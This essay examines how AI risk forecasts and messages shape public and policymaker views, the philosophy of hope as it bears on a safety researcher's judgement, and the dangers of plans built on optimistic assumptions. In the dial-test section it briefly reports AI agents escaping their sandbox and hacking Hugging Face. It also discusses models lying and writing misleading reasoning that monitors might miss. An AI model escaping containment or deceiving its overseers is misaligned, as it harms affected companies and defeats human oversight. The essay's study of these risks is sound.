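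Worry about AI and jobs has since become common outside experiments. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. But worry does not necessarily change what people want from the government. Zhang (2022) reached that conclusion about automation in a paper subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences".

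### What does change people's minds

People seem to respond more to the outcome a forecast predicts than to its date. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Each person received one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

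Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. This is fairly direct evidence that forecasting a good outcome from AI can reduce demand for precautions, but the effect is small. The statements also promised policies, so some people may have been reacting to those promises.

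Battiston and colleagues then offered all participants a choice of petitions to sign. People who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign one. Across the whole experiment, almost 43% said they intended to sign, about fourteen times the roughly 3% who did so on the petition website.

Reassuring information can also lower concern. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect employment. The information reduced their worries, although the response depended on what they already believed. If the information was accurate and they had been too worried, they were right to worry less.

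Decision-makers may react more strongly than the public. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Reading that AI displaces workers reduced managers' inclination to adopt it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The managers were only stating their intentions, but many of them could actually make that decision.

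Another approach is to help people imagine the event in their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a personal story with an AI system that suggested the next few words. In one experiment, the story was about the writer waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the writer's day. Comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same general topic or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

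The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations.

| Topic | Compared with | How close the risk felt | Support for policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security (894 people) | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

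The stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but they had a large effect on policy views only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because Americans are less politically divided about satellite security. They also used different policy questions in the second experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

AI risk could resemble either topic. In the science-funding experiment, the story had almost no effect on the policy views of people who already knew the subject fairly well. A similar exercise might therefore change the views of a newly appointed minister more than those of an official who has worked on AI for five years.

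Hearing the arguments at length may also change people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. Afterwards, the audience's median probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, had risen from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But there was no comparison group, and people who attend a public event about AI catastrophe are not a random sample, as their initial median of 50% suggests.

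### Message tests after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This gave people who warn about AI a real event to cite.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups, one in late July and one in August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

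The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard about. According to Engagious, many were horrified and no longer found catastrophic risks implausible.

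The explanation is believable because people can only accept a chief executive's warning if they trust someone who is building the technology and profits from it, whereas an incident requires much less trust. This would also fit Menon and Zhang's suggestion that an early date failed because people didn't find it credible.

The tests are very weak evidence, though. Engagious does not report how many people took part or how much their opinions changed. It also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, and admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes, or differences between the people in the two rounds, could have helped.

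Engagious doesn't name a client. It calls the message favouring regulation "pro-safety" and the optimistic one the "opposition" script, so it was apparently looking for arguments that would help one side. That is normal in message testing, but it makes the missing numbers more important.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. If the pattern is real, campaigners may not need to persuade the public that disaster is close before asking for precautions. They could still need a sense of urgency to get a busy legislature to act.

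### What happens when an early date is wrong

Someone who gives an early date to get attention may lose trust if the year passes without the predicted event. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised this problem in his newsletter, Import AI, in March 2025, where he worried that dramatising a particular misuse of AI could make advocates look like Chicken Little. If the danger then failed to appear, he wrote, "you’ve desensitized people to future risks".

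Clark (2025) made this remark in *What if the timelines are correct?* while asking whether he had been too cautious, though out of context it sounds like advice to keep quiet. He had supported only measures that would be useful on any timeline, and thought these would almost certainly be inadequate if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. The stronger steps he was considering included dramatic warnings, very strict laboratory security and compulsory testing before release. He listed the drawbacks of each but did not reach a conclusion.

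Weather forecasters have much more experience with false alarms. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. The study compared different areas, so other differences between them might explain part of this pattern.

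The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn ran an experiment in 2015 in which participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using temperature forecasts and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Frequent false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but reducing them slightly made little difference. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

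Tornado warnings are frequent, and people learn within hours whether a warning was right. Warnings about advanced AI may refer to a date years away, and few people have lived through several of them. Stating a probability is probably still useful for AI forecasts, because it affects how much trust a forecaster deserves to lose if the forecast is wrong.

Suppose a minister thinks a certain forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. If he is reliable, the chance he states is correct, and if he is an alarmist, the true chance is only 2%. He gives a 27% chance that advanced AI will arrive by a certain year, and it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the minister's probability that he is reliable should become:

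(0.5 × 0.73) ÷ (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.43

The minister's trust in the forecaster falls only from 50% to 43% because he gave a probability of 27%. If he had said 90%, it should fall to 9%. But if she remembers or a newspaper reports only the year, she will judge him as if he had been nearly certain.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay from 2025, proposes that people worried about AI should pause and rethink their focus on doom if the world in 2028 feels much as it did when the essay appeared. The essay argues that fear is useful in a burning house, which people can escape quickly, but would leave everyone exhausted and no safer in a house that sinks into quicksand over decades.

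The first commenter objects that 2028 is a poor test. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period, so they would expect a quiet 2028. A year may also be quiet because a warning worked. The essay admits that *AI 2027* was so widely read that it could have changed the events it predicted, which makes its failed predictions hard to interpret.

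### A forecast that moved later, then earlier

In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported a revised forecast from the AI Futures Project under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity. According to the article, the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, rather than in 2027 as in its scenario *AI 2027*, and expected superintelligence in 2034.

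The change also looked larger than it was. 2027 had been the group's "most likely" guess, and some members had always expected a later date. According to the Irish Examiner, Kokotajlo wrote that the group already expected a date after 2027 when the scenario came out, and had since moved it back only slightly. The most likely year in these forecasts comes well before the median, so comparing the old most likely year with a new median suggests a delay of several years even if the forecasters have hardly changed their minds.

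Commentators read the delay as a sign that the world is more complicated than the scenario allowed for. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said many people had moved their timelines later as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were, and he also pointed to "enormous inertia in the real world". Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, said that a superintelligent military computer would not automatically fit into twenty years of strategic documents. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, thought the term AGI had become less meaningful now that AI systems were quite general.

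None of them said that governments could therefore prepare less. Still, people often treat a new forecast as a win for their side. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord complains that people pick winners in the argument over short and long timelines, and "rub it in" when new evidence favours their side.

For anyone who did so in January, the benefit lasted only three months, because the project moved its dates earlier again in April. In November it moved them earlier still, by a larger amount.

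There is no good evidence that the January delay changed anyone's preparations. The Irish Examiner reports opinions but mentions no government, company or funder that cancelled or postponed a programme. It does say that the American vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a 2025 interview, so the original scenario had probably reached powerful people. A researcher could test whether the delay mattered by comparing safety budgets and deadlines before January, between January and April, and afterwards, but would need to separate the effect of the forecast from that of other news about AI.

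*Enough about AI timelines* argues that most revisions shouldn't change a good plan, and that a project which depends on every small update is probably too fragile to be worth doing. We can test this against the April revision, which moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. Suppose a laboratory started a two-year security programme that month, and the wait for an Automated Coder follows the same kind of distribution as in the earlier lead-time example, with a sigma of 1. The programme's chance of finishing before an Automated Coder arrives would be a little over 70% on the old median and about 55% on the new one.

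That difference is large enough to justify paying for a faster programme or preparing a temporary defence. But the laboratory should have started immediately on either forecast.

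## What hope is and what it costs in judgement

Even a laboratory that starts its security programme on time will need people to work on projects that will probably fail. Suppose Ines, a safety researcher, is building a tool that would examine an AI model's internal calculations to detect when it is lying. She gives the tool a 5% chance of working within two years, and she badly wants it to work.

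The project can still be a good bet. If it costs 2 units and a working tool would be worth 100, the expected gain is 5 units, or 3 after costs. A foundation that paid for forty independent projects like this would have an 87% chance of at least one success, and could decide from the numbers alone. Ines has only one project and knows she will probably spend two years on something that fails, so she may need hope to keep going.

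Whether hope would harm her judgement depends on what hope is. If hoping only means wanting something that might happen, her estimate can stay at 5%. If it means picturing success every evening, or behaving as though success were likely, her estimate may gradually rise, and anyone who relies on it could prepare too little.

### Wanting what might happen

In the 1960s, the philosophers R. S. Downie and J. P. Day set out versions of the standard account of hope, both quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017). According to Day, people hope for something when they wish for it and think it has some probability, however small. Downie also required the thing hoped for to be physically possible, which rules out hoping to get to work by flapping your arms.

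Certainty rules out hope as well. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, gives the example of watching a replay of a match he knows his team won. He can enjoy it again, but he can't hope for the result. The standard account sets no minimum probability above zero, so Ines would count as hoping at 0.5% as well as at 5%.

Optimism differs from hope because an optimist thinks the outcome is likely, or at least more likely than other people do on the same evidence. Ines isn't optimistic about her tool. On the standard account, her hope consists of a wish and an accurate estimate, and neither needs to distort her judgement.

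Ariel Meirav argues in *The nature of hope* (2009) that definitions of this kind also fit people who have given up. He imagines coming home with a lottery ticket. He and his wife want the money equally and agree that the chance of winning is one in 100,000, but he hopes to win and she doesn't.

His wife sounds more amused than desperate, so Ines's colleague Tomas may be a clearer case. Tomas also gives the tool a 5% chance and wants it just as much, but he has stopped opening the project folder because he can't see the point. The standard account doesn't easily explain why Ines hopes and Tomas despairs.

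Adrienne Martin found a similar gap between two people who both hope. Stonestreet describes her example in *How We Hope*, a review of Martin's 2014 book of the same name. Alan and Bess have advanced cancer, and both join a trial of a drug with a 1% chance of helping. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says the slim chance of a cure motivates her. Martin stipulates that they want a cure equally, yet Bess seems to hope for it more.

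### What might be missing

Bovens (2021) argues in *Hope* that hoping for something requires mental imaging, as well as wanting it and believing it possible. Mental imaging means thinking about the prospect and picturing what it would be like. He describes a Lana Del Rey fan who would gladly see her perform and knows she might come to town but hardly ever thinks about it, and he doesn't believe this fan is hoping.

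Critics reply that a despairing person can picture the outcome too, and that this may be part of why despair is painful. *Are Hopeful Imaginings Valuable?* also disputes the claim that hope requires imagery. Andrew Chignell proposes a variant that handles Tomas's case better. On his view, a hopeful person tends to focus on the outcome as possible, while a despairing person focuses on it as improbable. Ines thinks "it could work" and Tomas thinks "it almost certainly won't", and both are right.

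Meirav argues that hope involves an attitude to something outside the person, such as luck, nature or God, on which the person thinks the outcome depends. People hope if they see this external factor as good and despair if they don't. A sailor who thinks the gods favour her can therefore hope to survive a voyage, while one who thinks they are indifferent can't, even if he rates his chances higher.

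Milona offers two counterexamples in *Finding Hope*. An employee may hope to have the courage to report his boss's crimes next week, even though he thinks this is entirely up to him. And someone can hope that a corrupt political system will produce a good result for once without imagining that the system is on her side.

Martin looks instead at what people treat as a reason. Bess considers a 1% chance of a cure high enough to permit planning, daydreaming and feeling encouraged, and she treats her wish for a cure as a reason to do these things. For Martin, the evidence determines whether 1% is the right estimate, but what Bess may reasonably do with that estimate depends on her other goals. If a friend asks how she can be so cheerful, she can admit that the chance is tiny and explain that she would fall apart without it.

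Martin's account works less well for people who hope against their own better judgement. Stonestreet imagines Alan saying that he can't help hoping the drug will cure him. On Martin's account, only his wish should be beyond his control, because he could decide not to treat it as a reason.

Milona thinks the standard account needs only a small repair, a requirement that the belief in the possibility directly influence the desire. He describes a diner who wants a slice of pie and assumes she will get one. When she hears that the restaurant often runs out, she starts to hope and tries to catch the waiter's eye. Tomas believes there is a 5% chance that the tool will work, but the thought that affects him is that it won't, so his desire has become an idle wish.

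Milona doubts that Alan and Bess could want a cure equally and still differ as much as they do. A desire can be strong because it drives someone to act, occupies their thoughts, or feels intense. He thinks that if we compare Alan and Bess on each of these, we will find either that their desires differ or that the remaining difference is in how they regard their hope.

### Hope as the counterpart of precaution

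Pettit accepts that the standard account fits small hopes, such as hoping for apple pie at dinner. He thinks the hopes that carry people through difficulties work like precaution, and he explains them with common advice about building work. A homeowner who has agreed a price of $100,000 should make all her other plans as if the work will cost $110,000. She doesn't have to believe the higher figure, but she sets her belief aside when choosing the furniture so that an overrun won't hurt her.

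The assumption also keeps her steady. If one of the materials gets cheaper one morning, she doesn't run out and order a better kitchen.

On Pettit's account, hope is the same strategy applied to something a person wants. Someone who finds a 10% chance of success depressing may lose heart and barely try, which makes success even less likely. If she acts as if the chance were good, she can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". Pettit calls this "cognitive resolve".

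Ines's 5% presumably assumes that she will do the work properly. If discouragement reduced it to 1%, the expected gain would fall to 1 unit, less than the project's cost of 2. Her resolve restores the chance to 5%, which makes the project worthwhile again, but working as though the chance were 30% doesn't raise it to 30%.

| | Precaution | Hope, on Pettit's account |
|---|---|---|
| The prospect | Something she fears | Something she wants |
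| The danger | An unprotected loss | Losing heart |
| How she acts | As if the bad outcome will happen, or has a good chance | As if the good outcome will happen, or has a good chance |
| If things turn out otherwise | She has usually saved money she didn't need to | She may have relied on something that never arrives |

The last row is not part of Pettit's comparison, but it matters a great deal to planners. Suppose Ines's laboratory can buy a cruder backup test for 2 units, and will lose 20 units if it has no working test when it releases its next model. If her tool has a 5% chance of being ready, the expected loss without the backup is 19 units, so the laboratory should buy it. If Ines decides as if the chance were 50%, she puts the expected loss at 10 units and still recommends the backup. If she decides as if the chance were 95%, she puts it at 1 unit and recommends against buying the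 backup.

Pettit's definition permits assuming either that the prospect has a good chance or that it will come about, but the second assumption is far more dangerous here. Ines can also combine hope with precaution by acting as if the tool has a good chance when she decides whether to rewrite a failed program, and as if it will fail when she advises the laboratory about the backup. This is consistent as long as she remembers which assumption goes with which decision.

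Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually see themselves as acting on better odds than they have. They take the odds as they are and think them good enough to try. Milona objects that resolving to follow a hope is different from having one. A woman who has hoped for years to perform on Broadway may stop trying for her family's sake and still hope for it just as much.

Both objections seem right about many ordinary hopes. But even if Pettit is wrong about what "hope" means, people do adopt the strategy he describes, and it affects their judgement in the same way whatever we call it.

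### How hope can distort a forecast

None of these accounts requires Ines to believe that her chance is better than 5%. Hope harms her judgement only if it changes what she believes, notices or bothers to find out. The table shows how she would hope on each account and where the risk seems greatest. The philosophers discuss some of these risks, and others follow from their definitions.

| Account | How Ines hopes at 5% | Main risk to her judgement |
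|---|---|---|
| Standard (Downie, Day) | She wants the tool to work and thinks it might | Only the bias that any strong wish can cause |
| Bovens | She also pictures it working | Success starts to seem likelier |
| Chignell | She focuses on the fact that it could work | She overlooks ways it could fail |
| Pettit | She works as if it had a good chance | She avoids discouraging evidence, or comes to believe the assumption |
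| Meirav | She sees luck or her managers as being on her side | She stops checking whether they are |
| Martin | She treats 5% as enough to justify plans and daydreams | The daydreams inflate the odds, or she lets 5% justify too much |
| Milona | Her wish responds to the belief that it could work | Wishful thinking |

Bovens thinks people can hope while staying sober about the evidence, but that doing so is as hard as resisting peanuts within easy reach. He suggests two reasons. Vivid images are hard to tell from reality, which is why people are sometimes unsure whether they remember an event from early childhood or only heard about it later. People may also generalise from cases where hope makes success more likely, such as jumping across a creek, to cases where it has no effect, such as wanting sunshine for a Sunday picnic.

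Ines could easily make the second mistake, because her 5% is the product of two probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lying model leaves a trace she could detect, and a 50% chance that she can build the tool if it does. Determination might raise the 50% to 80%, which would raise her overall chance to 8%. But it can't affect whether the traces exist, so even perfect work wouldn't take her above 10%.

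Psychologists have some evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues later found that the effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. People who struggled to imagine a disease with vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. A researcher with a detailed picture of success may therefore be more prone to overestimate its likelihood than one with only a general wish to make AI safe.

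Ines's inflated estimate does the most harm when other people use it. If she tells a foundation that her project has a 15% chance of success when the real chance is 5%, the foundation may choose it over an equally valuable project with a 10% chance, and so halve its chance of funding a success.

Hope can also change what Ines notices without changing her estimate. Schopenhauer conceded that hope draws attention to some features of the world, but he thought it could make other relevant facts impossible to grasp. If Ines keeps asking how the tool might work, she may quickly spot a useful new dataset but take months to realise that her test models produce much clumsier lies than real ones would. Her 5% estimate could be right in January and too high by June because she missed evidence that should have lowered it.

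Martin worries that hopeful people get lost in fantasies about the outcome and neglect the steps towards it. Milona replies that a desire also directs attention to the steps, since somebody who wants coffee thinks about getting to the coffee shop. But people can think about how to succeed without considering how they might fail. The students in Buehler's experiments had thought about how to do the work and were still too optimistic.

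Some philosophers think these faults belong to hope itself. *Wanting to pull clouds*, a book project on the moral psychology of hope, links hope to inattention, passivity and excuse-making, even when the hope doesn't rest on lies or misconceptions.

A hopeful person may also stop looking for evidence. Pettit says he might ask a friend not to go through the facts with him, because a fragile hope might not survive them. He denies that this is self-deception, since he knows what he is doing and would admit it. This answers the charge of dishonesty well, but he still doesn't hear the evidence. Bovens gives the example of someone who doesn't see a doctor because they hope a mark on their skin is harmless.

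Suppose Ines could run a one-month pilot study before starting the full two years. If her method can work, the pilot will go well. If it can't, there is an even chance that the pilot will show this. She then has a 47.5% chance (0.95 × 0.5) of learning that the method is hopeless, so one month of work saves her about eleven months on average. If the pilot goes well, her chance of success rises from 5% to about 9.5%. If she skipped the pilot to protect her hope, she would also give up a slightly better than even chance of this good news.

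The last route runs from acting to believing. Pettit's hopeful person believes one number and acts on another. After a year of writing plans and answering questions on the assumption that the tool will work, Ines may no longer distinguish between them. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people partly work out what they believe by observing how they behave. If he was right, she might conclude from her year of confident work that she is confident the tool will work.

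Her colleagues are even more likely to make this mistake, because they see her plan but not her 5%. A new employee who finds six people working as though success were likely could reasonably conclude that it is. Pettit thinks groups often depend on this kind of shared resolve, and that they fall apart when members return to their private doubts. That gives each member a reason to keep quiet about the real odds. A group could end up in something like the denial that Bénabou modelled even if its members only wanted to keep each other's spirits up. Her team could avoid much of the confusion by writing the 5% at the top of the plan.

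The risks in Meirav's and Martin's accounts are less obvious. If Ines hopes because she sees her managers as allies, she may count their support twice. Her 5% estimate already includes the chance that they will give her enough computing time, so she shouldn't raise it just because they seem friendly.

On Martin's account, a hopeful person's estimate can stay accurate while she lets it justify more and more. She decides that a 5% chance is good enough for another month's work, then for promising a conference talk, and finally for telling the laboratory that it can do without the backup, which would be complacency in the strict sense.

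### What hope is worth

Some of what Bovens values in hope improves judgement. People who picture what they want tend to explore ways of getting it, and may discover that they want something else. He describes a journalist who hopes for a Pulitzer Prize, thinks about why, and decides there are better ways to have a worthwhile career. Ines might picture a laboratory using her tool and notice that the staff would need an answer within minutes, while her method takes days. Or she might realise that an early warning would be enough, and that a much simpler test could provide one.

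Bovens also argues that hope corrects an excessive fear of losing. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. He would lose money over a hundred tosses only if he lost at least 67 of them, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 2,000. Bovens thinks the single toss was also a good bet, since it gains $50 on average. In his view, hope helps people accept such bets by directing their attention to the gain, while fear helps them refuse bad ones.

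Ines is like the man with one toss, while the foundation with forty projects can think like the man with a hundred. Hope may help her accept a bet worth taking, but it would help her just as much to accept a bad one, such as the same project with a 1% chance of success. She therefore needs an accurate estimate before she can use hope safely.

William James asked what proof there is that being fooled by hope is worse than being fooled by fear. In this example, being fooled by hope is better. If the true chance is 5% and fear makes Ines give up, she forgoes an expected 3 units. If the true chance is 1% and hope keeps her going, she loses an expected 1 unit. The budget model usually gave the opposite result, but here Ines risks only the cost of her project. But if the laboratory skips the backup because of her hope, the loss is large again.

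In *Grit*, Morton and Paul defend people who are slow to lose confidence in their own projects. Psychologists use "grit" for the capacity to persevere with difficult, long-term goals. Morton and Paul argue that people often quit because they stop believing that more effort will lead to success, so a gritty person needs stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before she lowers her expectations. They think this can be rational up to a point, because evidence often permits more than one reasonable conclusion. A failed experiment might mean that Ines's method is wrong, or that her program has a bug.

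Their defence is weaker when the meaning of a setback is clear. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain failure is three times as likely if the method can't work as if it can. By Bayes' rule, one such failure should lower Ines's estimate from 5% to 1.7%, and a second, independent failure should lower it to 0.6%. The project is then worth continuing only if the remaining work costs less than about 0.6 units.

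If she waits until the second failure to revise her estimate but then counts both, she reaches 0.6% a little late. If she dismisses the first failure and forgets it, she stops at 1.7%, nearly three times too high. This kind of grit is therefore much safer if she keeps a record of her setbacks.

Morton and Paul add that how rational grit is for a person depends partly on whether they face severe scarcity or oppression. Somebody with no savings can't easily recover from years of misplaced effort. A short timeline might put Ines in a similar position. If advanced AI could arrive in three years, two years on a hopeless method would use up most of the time she has.

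Lisa Bortolotti goes further and defends some beliefs that are too optimistic. In *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (2018), she argues that they can contribute to success by keeping people engaged with goals they can influence. She has also developed the idea of "epistemic innocence", which applies to an irrational belief if it significantly benefits someone's knowledge in a way they couldn't easily have achieved otherwise. For example, an inflated belief in her tool might keep Ines running experiments that teach her things she would otherwise never learn.

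The second condition is hard to meet. If Ines could run the same experiments while believing her odds were 5%, Bortolotti's defence wouldn't excuse her inflated belief. It would apply only if she couldn't keep hoping, or at least keep working, without overestimating her odds.

### Hope without better odds

Many philosophers think she could. Catherine Rioux points out that people who pursue difficult goals usually have good evidence that they may fail. If seriously deciding to do something required them to believe they would do it, they would have to believe it against the evidence. Rioux argues that they can hope to succeed instead, so Ines can seriously decide to finish her tool while believing that she probably won't.

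Mara van der Lugt's *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), which is mainly about the climate crisis, separates commitment from expectation. Van der Lugt rejects the common idea that pessimists must be passive or fatalistic. A person can expect things to go badly, without being certain of it, and still work for a better outcome because it is worth working for. The Czech dissident Václav Havel made a similar distinction in the 1980s, describing hope as the certainty that something makes sense, however it turns out.

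A commitment that doesn't depend on expectations gives Ines no reason to inflate them, but it also leaves her without a rule for when to stop. If she would carry on at 5%, 0.6% or any other number, she could spend her career on a method that doesn't work. The solution may be to commit to the larger aim of making AI safe, whatever its prospects, and drop this particular tool if the pilot goes badly.

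Milona similarly thinks it can be rational to hope for a racially just society while thinking it extremely unlikely and feeling sad about that. Such a hope can be "patient", meaning that it has little effect on most days but makes people quicker to notice a chance to improve a voting law. It doesn't require them to act as if justice were near.

Others doubt that a nonzero chance is always enough to make hope rational. In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf argues that hope is permissible only when a person has adequate reasons for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think rational hope requires some minimum probability. Ines's 5% might well meet that minimum, but the question would become more pressing after one of the setbacks described above.

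The arguments so far concern what is possible or reasonable, but whether people can hope for years without raising their estimates is an empirical question. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Hoping against hope* examines whether hope can remain when optimism goes, and Bovens gives a case in which it does. A relative at the bedside of someone seriously ill may say they are still hoping but no longer hopeful, meaning they no longer assume things will be all right. The example is believable, but it doesn't show how long most people could stay in that state, or whether it would sustain them through two years of failed experiments.

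Evidence from real patients like Alan and Bess is less encouraging. In 2010, the physician and philosopher Daniel Sulmasy and colleagues published interviews with people joining early trials of cancer drugs. Many gave high estimates of their chance of benefiting and explained them by citing faith, hope or the need to stay positive. It's hard to know whether they believed the numbers or were using them to express an attitude. A foundation that asks Ines for her odds could have the same difficulty interpreting her answer.

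She also has some advantages over a patient. Her life doesn't depend on the result, and her colleagues can check her reasoning. If duty and routine are enough to keep her working, as duty was for some of the climate marchers, she doesn't need to protect her hope from the evidence.

A direct test would follow researchers whose projects have a low chance of success. Experimenters could ask them for private estimates of that chance, pay them for accuracy, and randomly assign half of them to spend a few minutes each day picturing success while the rest picture the day's work. Six months later, the experimenters would ask for new estimates and compare them with those of outsiders who had seen the same results.

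If the estimates of the people who pictured success had risen further above the outsiders' estimates, Bovens's worry about wishful thinking would be justified. If the gap had not grown and they had worked harder, Ines could daydream without misleading anyone. The experimenters would have to include the people who quit, because those who lose confidence are probably the most likely to leave. The remaining researchers could then look too optimistic even if none of them had changed their minds.

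## Plans built on favourable or unfavourable assumptions

If Ines's laboratory builds its safety plan around her lie detector, it is assuming that a tool with a 5% chance of success will work. Every plan rests on assumptions, and most are harmless, such as the laboratory's assumption that its building will have electricity. But plans for advanced AI often depend on much less certain things, such as a rival government keeping a promise. The standard defence for leaving a doubtful assumption in a plan is sometimes a good one.

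### "If this fails, we are doomed anyway"

Raemon (2024), in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, describes a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of an AI catastrophe. He keeps meeting people whose plans depend on a questionable assumption. Some say that if the assumption is false, everyone is doomed, so they might as well assume it's true.

Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI model's written reasoning accurately shows what the model is about to do. The team can build a system to monitor this reasoning or help negotiate an agreement against training dangerous models. If the reasoning is accurate, monitoring would lower the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points and the agreement would lower it by 2.

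If neither project would help when the reasoning is misleading, monitoring is worth 2 points on average (0.2 × 10) and the agreement is worth 0.4 (0.2 × 2). Monitoring would still be worth five times as much as the agreement if the chance of honest reasoning were only 1%, because the same probability multiplies both figures. The team can therefore choose its project as if the reasoning were honest.

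The answer changes if the agreement would also help when the reasoning is misleading. If it lowered the risk by 4 points in that case, its average value would be 3.6 points (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4), nearly twice that of monitoring. Any reduction above 2 points in that case would make the agreement the better project. The argument therefore works only if "doomed" is close to literally true, and people often use the word when they can't think of anything else to try.

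A plan can also do harm when its assumption is false. Suppose the monitoring system encourages the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, adding 3 points to the risk if the reasoning is misleading. Monitoring then raises the risk by 0.4 points on average, and the team would do better to do nothing.

At most, the argument helps the team choose between its own projects. A funder comparing this team with another still needs the 20% estimate, and so does a government deciding whether it needs a second line of defence. Like Pettit's hopeful person, the team is acting on a number it doesn't believe, so it should write its actual estimate next to the assumption.

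### A puzzle that looked impossible

While testing a planning workshop, Raemon saw people stop treating an assumption as doubtful. He used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players push blocks around to change the rules. Players normally learn how a level works by moving things and watching what happens. Raemon instead asked participants to write a complete plan before they touched anything, give each step a probability, and try to solve the level on the first attempt. He suggested they write down two or three guesses about any part of the level they didn't understand.

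Three fairly junior alignment researchers each did the exercise alone with him. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Each decided that the level was basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They didn't really believe the assumption but gave it a probability of about 70%, and it was false. Each then found another assumption, again gave it about 70%, and failed again. The same thing happened a third time, although one of them had cautiously gone down to 60%.

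All nine predictions were wrong. If each had had a 70% chance of being right and they had been independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 50,000. They weren't independent, since each person guessed repeatedly about the same level. But even if we count each person's three failures as one, the chance is only 2.7%.

This was an informal exercise with very few people and no comparison group. Raemon points out that the game's designers make its levels deliberately counterintuitive. His girlfriend got similar results with another group, where people said things like "I'm 90% sure". Raemon later tried the exercise on a mix of younger and more experienced people, several of them rather pessimistic, and thought they did better. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. A third gave roughly even odds on each of three attempts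 and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were.

The game's designers guarantee that every level has a solution, so a player who has ruled out every possibility but one can conclude that the last one works. These researchers, however, had ruled out only the possibilities they could think of. Nobody has guaranteed that people can solve alignment, let alone in the time available, so the fact that a plan needs an assumption is even weaker evidence that the assumption is true in AI research than in the game.

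Raemon noticed that he spent too long on the parts of a puzzle where he could make some progress. He worries that AI researchers do the same. Experiments on today's models give quick results, and it's easy to assume they will apply to a superintelligence. He is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if those were wrong.

### How assumptions multiply

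If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 33% (0.8^5). Someone who accepts the assumptions one at a time may never notice this, because each looks fairly safe.

In the other 67% of cases, at least one assumption fails. If most researchers make the same five assumptions, hardly anyone will do the work that would help in those cases, even though they are twice as likely as the case where all five hold. The argument for spreading effort across early and late timelines applies here too.

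The five assumptions may not be independent. A government competent enough to negotiate a treaty is probably more likely to enforce it. If the first assumption is 80% likely, and each later one is 95% likely once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold rises to 65%.

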